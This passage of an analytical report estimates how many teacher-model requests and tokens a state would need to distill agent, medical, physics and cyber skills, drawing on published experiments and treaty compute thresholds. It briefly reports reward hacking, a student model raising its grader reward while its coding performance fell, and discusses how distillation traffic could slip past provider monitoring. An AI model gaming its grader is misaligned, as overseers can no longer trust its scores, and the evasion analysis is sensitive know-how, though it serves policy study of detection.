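Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, claim that an agent's skill comes from a few well-chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data. They trained GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories of software development and research work. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of long multistage tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5. The same model trained on a public set of 10,000 examples reached only 47.8.

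The gain on AgencyBench is large, but it may not measure general agent skill. AgencyBench lists only ten tasks, and one is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, starting with the basic rules and ending with an advanced computer opponent. The paper's sample query also asks for a web version of Gomoku built up in the same way. If that query is among the 78 training queries, the student trained on something very close to a test task.

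The improvement also largely disappears on other benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues report that the average over a wider group of tests rose from 43.0 to 57.2, but this average includes AgencyBench. The seven other scores in the table average 42.1 before training and 45.6 after. When the researchers ran those tests without SII CLI, their command-line environment, the reported average rose only from 48.7 to 50.0.

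There is a simpler explanation for these numbers: the student may mostly have learned to work in SII CLI, the environment where the researchers recorded all 78 trajectories. Without extra training, GLM-4.5 did worse on the other tests inside SII CLI than outside it, so the environment apparently handicapped it. The comparison with larger datasets has the same weakness, because other groups made those datasets. Training on two of them, with 260 and 7,610 examples, left GLM-4.5 worse on AgencyBench than it was without extra training, which suggests they matched the test poorly.

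The starting point also matters, since GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it for tool use and agentic work. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, rose from 17.0 to 34.3 on the same 78 examples, still below the larger model's score before this training. This looks like elicitation, as with the thousand-example math sets. A state that already has a strong agent could use a set this small to adapt it to a new environment. SWE-smith's student, which started at 6.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, is a better guide to what it takes to build the skill in a weaker model.

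The 78 examples also took much more work than their number suggests. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, or 3.3 million in all. GPT-5 produced them with four doctoral students, who repeated each task until it succeeded, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed. For 18 of the 78 queries, the researchers first sampled 10,000 code changes from GitHub and had GPT-5 turn them into several thousand candidate queries. That step alone may have taken up to 10,000 requests, which is a small number for a provider but over 100 for each of the 78 examples.

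### What the student's developer has to build

Much of the work of collecting agent data doesn't involve the teacher. An agent needs a working copy of the software it will repair, with every dependency installed, and tests that check whether the repair succeeded. Building these by hand is slow. Yang and colleagues estimate that it took 38 hours of labor to get 11 usable tasks from Flask, a popular Python web framework, using the method behind SWE-bench.

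The newer method sets up each codebase once and then breaks it in many ways to create tasks. Producing 267 tasks from Flask took 10 minutes of setup and $2.47 in model fees. All 50,000 tasks cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Their environments fit in 295 gigabytes, whereas the older method would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes. The teacher's 17,906 attempts could have cost much more than creating the tasks, up to about $36,000 at the limit of $2 per attempt.

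Tasks that take less work to build may teach the student less. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), a project that built its tasks from real code changes, also distilled students on tasks from SWE-smith and from SWE-Gym, an older and much smaller set of real issues. The SWE-smith student did slightly worse than the SWE-Gym one. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, trained on the project's own tasks, rose from 22.0 to 64.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. So a state can make up for some missing teacher output with engineering work, because each trajectory seems to teach more when the task is realistic.

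Each attempt also needs its own isolated machine for running commands, but that machine can use ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Afterward, the developer has to convert the trajectories to the format the student will use. Yang's team found that training on Claude's trajectories in their original format didn't work, and *ZGCM-1* reports a substantial loss when the training format differs from the one used later. It also reports that students trained only on agent data followed instructions less precisely, so a project may need general examples as well.

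Training itself still takes little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for three passes over the 5,000 trajectories in the worked example takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, 1 percent of the monitored threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The teacher's provider doesn't see this training, and all it sees of the test environments is the text of the commands and results that the agent program sends back.

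## Domain skill in medicine, physics and cybersecurity

In the math and coding projects, the student's base model had already been trained on a lot of text about the subject, and the teacher's answers mostly taught it to use that knowledge. In a specialist field, the student may lack some of the facts. It can learn a missing fact from the teacher's answers only if at least one of them contains it, so the amount of teacher output needed should grow with the number of missing facts.

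### The 2023 imitation study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers could cheaply reproduce it, as many developers believed in early 2023. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 (1.5 billion parameters) and two of Meta's first LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output.

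The researchers collected most of this output without making any requests. They took about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats, 27,000 answers from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. They also built a narrow set for Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. They took ten questions with answers from the test's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it produce 6,000 more.

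Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The students did much worse on tests with fixed answers, such as Natural Questions:

| Model | No ChatGPT data | Broad data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The broad data made both students worse at factual questions. No amount of it improved their coding or general knowledge, whereas a larger base model helped on every test. The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after 150 million tokens it did so in 81 percent. It also adopted an authoritative tone in nearly all its answers, which crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake for accuracy.

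The narrow set of 6,000 short examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT, but the experiment doesn't separate learning facts from learning the format. The test counts only answers that match the reference exactly, so a student can gain points just by learning to reply in a few words. The long, chatty answers in the broad data would have the opposite effect. Gudibande and colleagues favor the view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has. They warn that training it on answers outside that knowledge may teach it to guess.

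They concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks from such weak base models would take a dataset much closer in size to a pre-training corpus, which is about a thousand times larger than the dataset they used.

The study had recommended improving base models, and by 2025 they were much better. Teacher models had also begun to output their reasoning. Students trained on R1's reasoning traces gained tens of points in math and code, so the finding that imitation doesn't improve problem-solving no longer holds. LIMO's tests with an older base model and with short worked solutions suggest that both changes mattered.

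The finding about facts has held up better. On competition math, DeepSeek's 32B student nearly matched Dev2, the checkpoint that generated its reasoning examples, but it trailed Dev2 by 8.6 points on graduate-level science questions.

### Medicine with a thousand and 23,000 traces

Medicine is a good test of the difference between facts and reasoning because its exam questions require both. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the s1 recipe to medicine with training sets of two sizes.

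The researchers started with 196,157 questions from public datasets, mostly Indian medical entrance exams. They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 37,816. R1 answered each of these once, and the researchers kept the correct answers.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Initial pool | 196,157 |
| Too hard for both Qwen models, sent to R1 | 37,816 |
| Correct answers | 23,504 |
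| After removing duplicates and test questions | 23,493 |
| Smaller set, balanced across specialties and sources | 1,000 |

The yield was 62 percent, close to the best estimate for DeepSeek's own set. The traces were much shorter than in math, with most around 1,000 tokens and none over 8,000. The 37,816 responses probably totaled 40 to 60 million tokens, about a quarter of what s1 collected from Gemini. The researchers used R1 through SiliconFlow, a company that hosts open models, so DeepSeek would not have seen the requests.

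The next table shows the results. The average covers ten medical scores. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and MedXpertQA is a harder test of expert knowledge.

| Student | R1 traces | Average | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 51.3 | 61.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 57.8 | 71.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23,000 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
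| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 60.7 | 75.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 68.2 | 83.5 | 25.5 |

The first thousand traces raised the small student's average by 6.5 points, and the next 22,500 added only 2.6, or about 2 points per tenfold increase in data. The second gain is uncertain. A separate comparison in the same paper gave averages of 56.6 and 58.8 for the same two training sets, so differences of about a point mean little. Part of the first gain didn't need a teacher, because prompting the untrained 7B model to think step by step raised its average to 53.4.

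The size of the base model mattered more than the amount of data. The 7B student trained on 23,000 traces only matched the untrained 32B model, which gained 7.6 points when trained on a thousand traces. A rough comparison with UltraMedical, an earlier project with a set of 410,000 medical instructions, suggests how much the traces themselves may help. One of UltraMedical's 8B models averaged 60.3 on the same tests, the same as Huang's 7B student with 23,000 traces, though the two started from different base models.

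Huang and colleagues also looked at individual failures, including a question that depended on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B student trained on 1,000 traces didn't use this fact and answered incorrectly, despite reasoning for longer than the other students. The 7B student trained on 23,000 traces and the 32B student trained on 1,000 both answered correctly after fairly short reasoning. One example isn't enough to tell whether the larger training set supplied the fact or only helped the 7B student recall it.

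Making the students reason longer didn't fill such gaps. Accuracy stopped improving at about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and appending "Wait", which had helped s1 in math, did little here. In one case, the student first gave the right answer, then introduced a false fact while rechecking and changed its answer.

Other medical projects also found modest returns. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 34,293 traces in English, Italian and Spanish, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Putting two closely related traces in the prompt worked better than training on the whole set, and doing both worked best. Giving a model something to look up can therefore partly replace training it on facts. This requires a well-organized collection of reliable text, which doesn't have to come from a teacher.

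Exam scores may also overstate what a student model has learned about medicine. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical distillation, found that students' final answers improved while their written reasoning got worse. The reasoning was worse even when the researchers compared only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Checking only the final answer, as Huang's team did, lets such flaws into the training set. A developer who also needs sound reasoning would have to check each step, which would reject more of the teacher's outputs and so require more requests.

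### Where specialist models get their facts

Developers of specialist models usually teach the model facts about the field before training it on example answers. They do this through continued pre-training, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on text from the field. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) says this step gives a model specialized medical knowledge, which SFT then builds on. Lu (2025) similarly writes in *On-Policy Distillation* that training between pre-training and post-training teaches domain knowledge, while post-training elicits behavior. Alibaba's security researchers followed this order for a cybersecurity model in *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), with continued pre-training first, then SFT and RL.

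This matters for a monitor because most of the text can come from textbooks, journals and manuals. A state without a medical model can train one on medical literature without querying a closed provider's model. By the usual formula for training compute, a 32-billion-parameter student could train on about 52 billion tokens of such text before reaching the monitored threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Filling gaps in public knowledge therefore adds more to a project's computation than to its traffic with closed providers.

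A state might still want a teacher to supply facts, because a strong model can write clean explanations of exactly the topics the student lacks. The volume would then depend on the number of missing facts, F, how many times the student needs to see each one in a different context, r, and the number of tokens needed to explain it, t:

teacher tokens = F × r × t

Teaching 100,000 facts in ten contexts each, at 200 tokens per explanation, would take 200 million tokens. That requires a million requests with one explanation per request, or 100,000 if each response covers ten facts. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a thousand examples can't be enough. A student model can apply one way of reasoning to thousands of problems, but it has to learn facts such as the path of each artery separately.

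The student in the 2026 chemistry experiment was still improving at 360,000 examples, which is consistent with this pattern. It may have needed so much data because chemistry has many separate facts and rules, or because it learned without reasoning traces. The largest medical set here, *ReasonMed* (2025), is similar in size, with 370,000 examples. A model also condensed each example into a short answer, which brings the total to at least 740,000 model responses.

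### Physics and the argument about new domains

Lambert argues that SFT on a teacher's answers is probably most useful when a developer extends a model to a new domain. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which he says American companies are far ahead. A developer trying to catch up would gather some physics prompts, collect a frontier model's answers, and use those answers for a first round of SFT.

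This is consistent with the 2023 study, which found that imitation failed where the base model was weak, if "new" means new to post-training. A large base model in 2026 has almost certainly been trained on plenty of physics text, but its developer may never have trained it to work through a research problem. Training on the teacher's answers would teach it how, much as training on R1's traces did for math. If the base model lacked the physics knowledge itself, a first round of SFT would probably give poor results.

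Lambert bases this judgment on experience and gives no experiment or number for physics. His figure of about a million prompts is for SFT sets in general, so one subject should need fewer. DeepSeek's set had about 10,000 science examples and OpenThoughts3 had 100,000, so 10,000 to 100,000 kept examples is a reasonable guess for a first physics set. However, neither set was aimed at research-level problems.

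The supply of problems may limit such a project more than access to the teacher does. Huang and colleagues could draw on almost 200,000 exam questions with known answers, and research physics has nothing comparable. The developer could ask for several answers to each problem, as OpenThoughts3 did, but problems at this level are hard for the teacher. If it solved one in five, keeping 10,000 correct answers would take 50,000 requests, and keeping 100,000 would take 500,000. A provider might recognize that traffic more easily by its content than by its volume, since few customers send thousands of research-level physics problems.

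Lambert also says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the newest American model at the time, came out too late to have had much influence on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, though it could help their successors. He doubts that developers use the strongest models as graders during RL on a large scale, because they cost too much and the benefit would be small.

### Cybersecurity and the value of exact traces

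Lambert thinks a teacher's answers would be very hard to train on without its reasoning. Closed providers hide that reasoning, so if he is right, their responses should be much less useful to a state than the same number from an open-weight model. OpenAI tested this in an internal study it described on November 20, 2026.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* tested how much additional cyber capability a teacher's exact reasoning traces would transfer to a student. Every training run started from the same pretrained student and used coding and defensive security tasks. The baseline student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool interactions that a customer normally sees. The other student had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

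Okdiario's Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* gives the fullest account of the results. An inference budget here is the amount of computation a student model may use on a task.

| Stage of training | Inference budget | Better student |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | not given | Exact traces, in most cases |
| After further training | Largest tested | Exact traces |
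| After further training | Smaller | Visible output |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the further training was RL and that exact traces kept their advantage at "higher inference budgets", which could mean more than one budget. Okdiario reports the advantage only at the largest budget.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills, but the results only partly support this. Exact traces clearly helped before RL, but after RL the student without them did better at most budgets, if Okdiario's version is right. The advantage that exact traces keep at large budgets still matters, because a state with a serious purpose would be willing to pay for one. The student trained on full traces may do worse at smaller budgets because it thinks longer and performs poorly when it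 has to stop early, but OpenAI is not reported to have measured anything that tests this.

The comparison also measures only the extra benefit of exact traces, not how much the student learned from visible output alone. Attackers could still get the benefit of visible output without recovering any hidden traces. That benefit may be considerable for security work, because an agent's commands and their results already show much of how it solved the task. However, the poor results with GPT-5.3-Codex as a teacher of software agents suggest that visible output alone may be less useful, if missing reasoning was the cause.

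The reports of OpenAI's study omit most of the information needed to estimate teacher volume: the number of examples or tokens, the yield, the sizes of the teacher and student, and the benchmark scores. They also omit how many times OpenAI repeated each run, so the reversal at smaller budgets could be due to chance. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the RL as lightweight. A longer RL run might have closed or widened the gap between the students.

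The students trained on ordinary coding and defensive work, and OpenAI studied them because such training may also build skills for attacks. A provider that looks only for harmful requests could therefore miss a project like this.

### How missing knowledge and hidden reasoning change the estimate

The amount of teacher output needed to distill domain skill varies by three orders of magnitude, depending mostly on what the student already knows. The second row below assumes that the developer chooses its questions before querying R1 and gets the same 62 percent yield as Huang's team.

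| Project | Kept examples | Requests to the teacher | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, factual questions, 13B | 6,000 | at most about 6,000 | 20 to 27 |
| Huang and colleagues, medicine, 32B | 1,000 | about 1,600 | 60.7 to 68.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, medicine, 7B | 23,493 | about 38,000 | 51.3 to 60.3 |
| Chemistry experiment of 2026 | 360,000 | about 3 million | 19.3 to 32.5, compared with 50,000 examples |

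If the base model already knows the field, a few thousand requests can produce most of the gain available from a small set of traces. If it lacks the field's facts and the state wants the teacher to supply them, the estimate rises to hundreds of thousands or millions of requests. The state can avoid much of this increase by using a larger base model or training on published literature. A high estimate is therefore most realistic for knowledge that public text doesn't cover well, such as practical methods that specialists rarely write down. None of these experiments tested whether distillation can transfer that kind of knowledge.

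Token counts rise less than request counts because the answers can be short. Huang's medical project used about 1,000 tokens per response, compared with the 10,000 assumed for math. A monitor who looked for long responses would be more likely to miss the medical project.

Hidden reasoning also affects the estimate, because the provider generates more tokens than the customer receives. If a model writes 10,000 hidden tokens and shows the customer 500 for each request, then over 100,000 requests the provider generates 1.05 billion tokens and the customer receives 50 million. The provider can count the full total from its own records, but an inspector who finds the training set sees only the 50 million.

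Each visible example is also likely to teach less than a full trace, at least during SFT, so a state may need more examples or more RL of its own. OpenAI's reported results don't show how many visible examples would match one full trace. If a visible example taught half as much, the state would need twice as many requests. For a student that already reasons well, collecting more answers might not help at all. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary SFT on medical data with answers but no reasoning lowered the score of Olmo-3-7B-Think and shortened its responses, because the training penalized long reasoning. A method in which the model acted as its own teacher avoided this damage. The training method therefore seems partly responsible, and better methods could reduce the number of extra requests needed when reasoning is hidden.

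## Small seeds followed by the student's own reinforcement learning

Nearly all the students described so far learned only by imitating a teacher's text. A developer can instead use a few thousand traces, called cold-start data, to get the student reasoning, then improve it with RL on its own answers. This method needs very little teacher text but far more computation than SFT alone.

### DeepSeek's cold start

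DeepSeek trained R1 this way. Its researchers collected "thousands" of reasoning prompts (*DeepSeek-R1* gives no exact number) and sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero, DeepSeek's own RL-only model, so they needed no outside teacher. They kept the correct, readable answers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, guided by examples that human annotators had prepared.

If a state collected a similar seed from someone else's model, with 5,000 prompts, four attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would need 20,000 requests and 200 million teacher tokens. The number of requests is about a seventieth of that estimated for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

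The table gives scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, before any RL | 15.6 | – | – | – |
| R1-Zero, RL with no seed | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Dev1, after the seed | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2, after the seed and RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |

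On AIME, the seed accounts for about three-quarters of the gain from V3-Base to Dev2. But R1-Zero, which had no seed, scored higher than Dev2, so the seed wasn't necessary for math. DeepSeek used the seed mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read, and attributes Dev1's lower reasoning scores to the seed's small size.

The seed was small, but producing it took a lot of compute. Training R1-Zero took more than twice as many chip-hours as training R1 itself. A state that got its first few thousand traces from another company's model could skip a run like R1-Zero's, which is probably the main benefit of a small seed.

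### How on-policy distillation works

In SFT, the student sees only text the teacher would write. If it later makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has no practice recovering, and the errors can compound over a long answer. This may be why SWE-smith's student repeated the same command in loops.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers but still uses a teacher to correct them. Lu, of the American company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the procedure:

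1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The developer runs the answer through the teacher. The teacher writes nothing, and only computes how likely it would have been to produce each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token x gets the reward log p_T(x) − log p_S(x), where p_T is the teacher's probability for it and p_S the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with negative rewards less likely and tokens with positive rewards more likely.

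If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the reward is log 0.01, or about −4.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The negative of the average reward over the student's own text is called the reverse KL divergence, and training pushes it toward zero.

Ordinary RL usually gives one reward for a whole answer. Lu compares this to playing chess and learning only who won, and compares on-policy distillation to having someone rate each move. In one of his examples, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan by doing the arithmetic, but didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the earlier tokens.

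### The Thinking Machines experiment

Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, which brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024. He then compared ways of raising the score to 70 percent. On-policy distillation did this in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four student answers each, or about 308,000 answers.

| Route from 60 percent | AIME 2024 | Further teacher work | Further compute, teacher and student |
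|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT | about 70 (extrapolated) | 1.6 million responses written | 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| On-policy distillation | 70 | 308,000 student answers scored | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

By this count, on-policy distillation took about 30 times less compute than SFT. The ratio falls to 9 if the SFT responses already exist and the compute used to generate them isn't counted. Both ratios depend on the extrapolated row, since Lu didn't train on 2 million prompts. He could also draw on results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had reported a score of 67.6 after 17,920 GPU hours of RL on a similar student, and 74.4 after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

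Lu's compute estimate implies that the teacher processed at most 1.3 billion tokens, assuming two operations per parameter per token. A provider that offered such scoring would receive several hundred thousand requests with long inputs and almost no generated text.

The student in this experiment had already learned from 400,000 teacher responses, half as many as in DeepSeek's set, so the result doesn't show that on-policy distillation works from a small seed. In another experiment, Lu skipped SFT. He trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on math problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in under 10 steps, where RL had needed 70. It came close even when Lu used a single prompt and 5,120 answers to it. But a state querying another company's model wouldn't have a teacher trained from its own student's base model.

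### Several teachers at once, and teachers from outside

Developers now use the method mainly to combine skills within their own models. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, use RL to train copies of one SFT model into specialists, each in a different subject. The original model then answers prompts from every subject, and the specialist in each prompt's subject scores the answer.

When the student was Qwen3-30B-A3B and the specialists covered math, instruction following and software engineering, the combined model recovered 94 percent of the specialists' average gain, compared with 88 percent for joint RL on all three subjects. The combined model needed about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering to reach its plateau, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject.

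*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models developed with this approach, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists. A technical report that mentions distillation may therefore be referring only to distillation between a company's own models, which produces no traffic at other providers. The method's advantage is also in some doubt, because *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned SFT-style distillation does just as well.

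Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the math specialist as the teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model with better math scores but from a different lineage.

| Math teacher | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Own specialist | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.6 | 51.6 |

The stronger teacher did not improve the student's score on one test and lowered it on the other. In a variant that matched the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the AIME 2025 score fell below 1. At the start of training, the outside teacher's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's, which the researchers think made training unstable. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports similar problems with teachers that had gone through different SFT, even when they shared the student's base model. So even if a closed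 provider offered token probabilities, its strongest model might be a poor teacher.

### Closed teachers and text-only variants

A state usually can't run on-policy distillation against a closed model, because closed APIs rarely return the token probabilities the method needs. The teacher and student may also split text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities can't be compared directly.

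Researchers have looked for substitutes that use only text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 replies from GPT-5-Chat to ordinary chat prompts. They trained a discriminator model to distinguish these replies from the student's, and rewarded the student for replies the discriminator classified as the teacher's. Training needed no further requests to GPT-5-Chat after the initial collection. Replies were capped at 1,536 tokens, so the teacher wrote at most about 300 million tokens.

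The gains were small. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on a score assigned by GPT-4o, while SFT on the same replies gave 50.6. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, below the student, so the score probably reflects the style of a chat reply more than the model's ability.

Hong, Wang and colleagues had more success with math in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). For each problem, the teacher writes four solutions and the student writes eight. The teacher then compares the two sets and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria, such as whether a solution factorizes an expression correctly. It judges each student solution against these criteria, and the student's reward is the weighted share of criteria the solution meets.

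With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.2 to 65.0 on AIME 2024, while the discriminator method reached 27.5. Having a teacher judge answers without the criteria gave 62.5, so most of the gain didn't depend on the criteria. It may not have depended much on the teacher either, because Qwen3-4B has a reasoning mode that was off in this test, and RL may have restored an ability the model already had. The main comparison leaves out the obvious control, a run that rewarded correct final answers.

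This approach reduces the number of tokens in the student's training set but not the number of requests. Each problem requires four solutions, one list of criteria and between 8 and 96 judgments, depending on whether the teacher checks the criteria together or one at a time. A single pass over the roughly 17,000 training problems therefore takes between 220,000 and 1.7 million requests.

### The teacher as grader

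A simpler arrangement uses the teacher only to grade. The student answers, the teacher scores the answers, and RL trains the student to score higher. This is useful for tasks such as writing, where no automatic check exists. Math and programming problems with known answers or tests don't need a teacher to grade them, because a program can check the student's work.

Grading each student answer takes one request, so the volume depends on the length of the RL run. Ma and colleagues trained each specialist on 150,000 to 175,000 answers, a reasonable size for a modest run. The table assumes the grader reads 5,000 tokens per answer and replies with either a 20-token score or a 300-token explanation.

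| RL run | Requests | Output, bare scores | Output, with explanations | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject | 175,000 | 3.5 million tokens | 53 million | 0.9 billion |
| Three subjects | 500,000 | 10 million | 150 million | 2.5 billion |
| As long as R1-Zero's | 5.3 million | 107 million | 1.6 billion | 27 billion |

A modest run therefore sends about nine times as many requests as the 5,000-prompt seed and gets back at most a quarter as many tokens. A provider looking for large amounts of generated text would miss it, but might notice thousands of requests that repeat the same grading instructions. If the grader reasons before it replies, the provider would also count the hidden tokens, which at 1,000 per judgment would add 175 million for one subject. The request figures are somewhat low because they exclude the groups of answers that Ma and colleagues discarded for giving no useful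 signal, which a grader would also have had to judge.

A developer can limit requests to the grader by training a separate model to imitate it. For R1, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each and kept 66,000 pairs, which took at least 264,000 judgments. DeepSeek trained a reward model on those pairs and used it to grade answers during the RL run, with no further calls to V3. If another company had provided V3, it would have seen the requests stop before the RL began.

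A well-known weakness of model graders is that the student learns to score well with them without getting better at the task. In one DeepSeek run, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used its preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek used Claude in a pipeline of this kind, but Lambert says the number of samples was very small and guesses that DeepSeek used them to start an internal model or run a small experiment.

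### Trading teacher output for computation

The best published figures for the compute cost of a seed-and-RL project come from DeepSeek. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 ran on the same chips for about 80 hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero cost $202,000 and R1 cost $82,000.

The FLOP estimate for these hours depends heavily on the method. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, which are about as fast as the chips used, R1-Zero's 101,000 hours would come to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the 10²³ at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits post-training. But if the model's 5.3 million answers averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the usual formulas give only about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP for generating them and training on them, which is close to the treaty's threshold for monitoring. RL probably leaves chips idle much of the time, for example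 while the longest answers finish, and the formulas omit some of the work on long texts.

A monitor would thus be more likely to detect the chips than to catch the run through a FLOP limit. The 512 chips are 32 times the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. On 16 chips, R1-Zero's run would take about 260 days, if a model that size could be trained on them at all.

Hardware checks work less well for small students. On 16 comparable chips, the Qwen team's 17,920 GPU hours of RL on an 8B model would take about 47 days, and its 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation would take under 5. Using less teacher output makes a project easier to detect from its chip use only if the student is large or the RL run is long.

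### The dispute over how much distillation still matters

US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI companies' strategy. Lambert thinks its importance is declining, because RL now contributes more of a model's final performance. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues on his blog that the effect of distilling from frontier models has been overstated. He thinks distilled text mostly serves as cold-start data, the big improvements come from RL on checkable tasks, and losing access to American models wouldn't hold Chinese companies back much.

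Millidge's best evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without a seed. It isn't a perfect test, because V3-Base's training data from the web included many answers by OpenAI's models. Still, the result suggests that a capable developer can replace a seed for a few hundred thousand dollars. He adds that such a developer can sample many answers from its own model and train on the best, or pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. Zyphra prefers to distill because it is much cheaper.

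The claim that RL produces the big improvements is harder to defend in general. Ma and colleagues give scores before and after RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B and for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B, after SFT | After RL | MiMo-V2-Flash, after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 42.7 | 78.4 | 55.4 | 68.9 |
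| SWE-bench Verified | 35.8 | 51.2 | 67.8 | 74.2 |

RL made a large difference to instruction following and a moderate one to software engineering. In math, MiMo-V2-Flash already scored 89.3 before its specialist RL began. These figures don't show how much outside teachers contributed, because a company can write its SFT data with its own models. At least some of the Qwen student's SFT data came from open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

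The agencies' claim also goes beyond what is known. Large campaigns show that companies considered the output worth collecting, but not how much it improved their models. Nobody has published a comparison of two frontier-scale models trained with and without a closed teacher's text. Lambert points out that smaller open models are often the better teachers and that the strongest open models are now very good. A Chinese company could therefore depend heavily on distillation but not on closed American models.

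Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Its evidence is thin. Distilling R1 into Qwen models seems to have reduced the pre-training compute needed by orders of magnitude judging by MATH scores, but only several-fold judging by GPQA. DeepSeek trained these students on text from R1, not on its token probabilities as Epoch AI says, so the example is more relevant to closed APIs than Epoch AI supposes.

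SFT can still save a state a lot of compute, even if Lambert is right that its share of performance is shrinking. DeepSeek's few thousand traces carried over much of what R1-Zero had learned in 101,000 chip-hours. If a newer teacher has gone through ten times as much RL, a seed of the same size could save the student's developer far more compute, provided the student is strong enough to learn from it.

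## The extraction campaigns that providers reported in 2026

Only the providers have published counts for the campaigns that American providers disclosed in 2026, whereas in the research projects the student's developers reported how much teacher output they used. The largest campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges, roughly a hundred times the 1.4 million requests estimated for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. These counts measure what the accused companies collected, which may be far more than they needed.

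### The disclosures and their volumes

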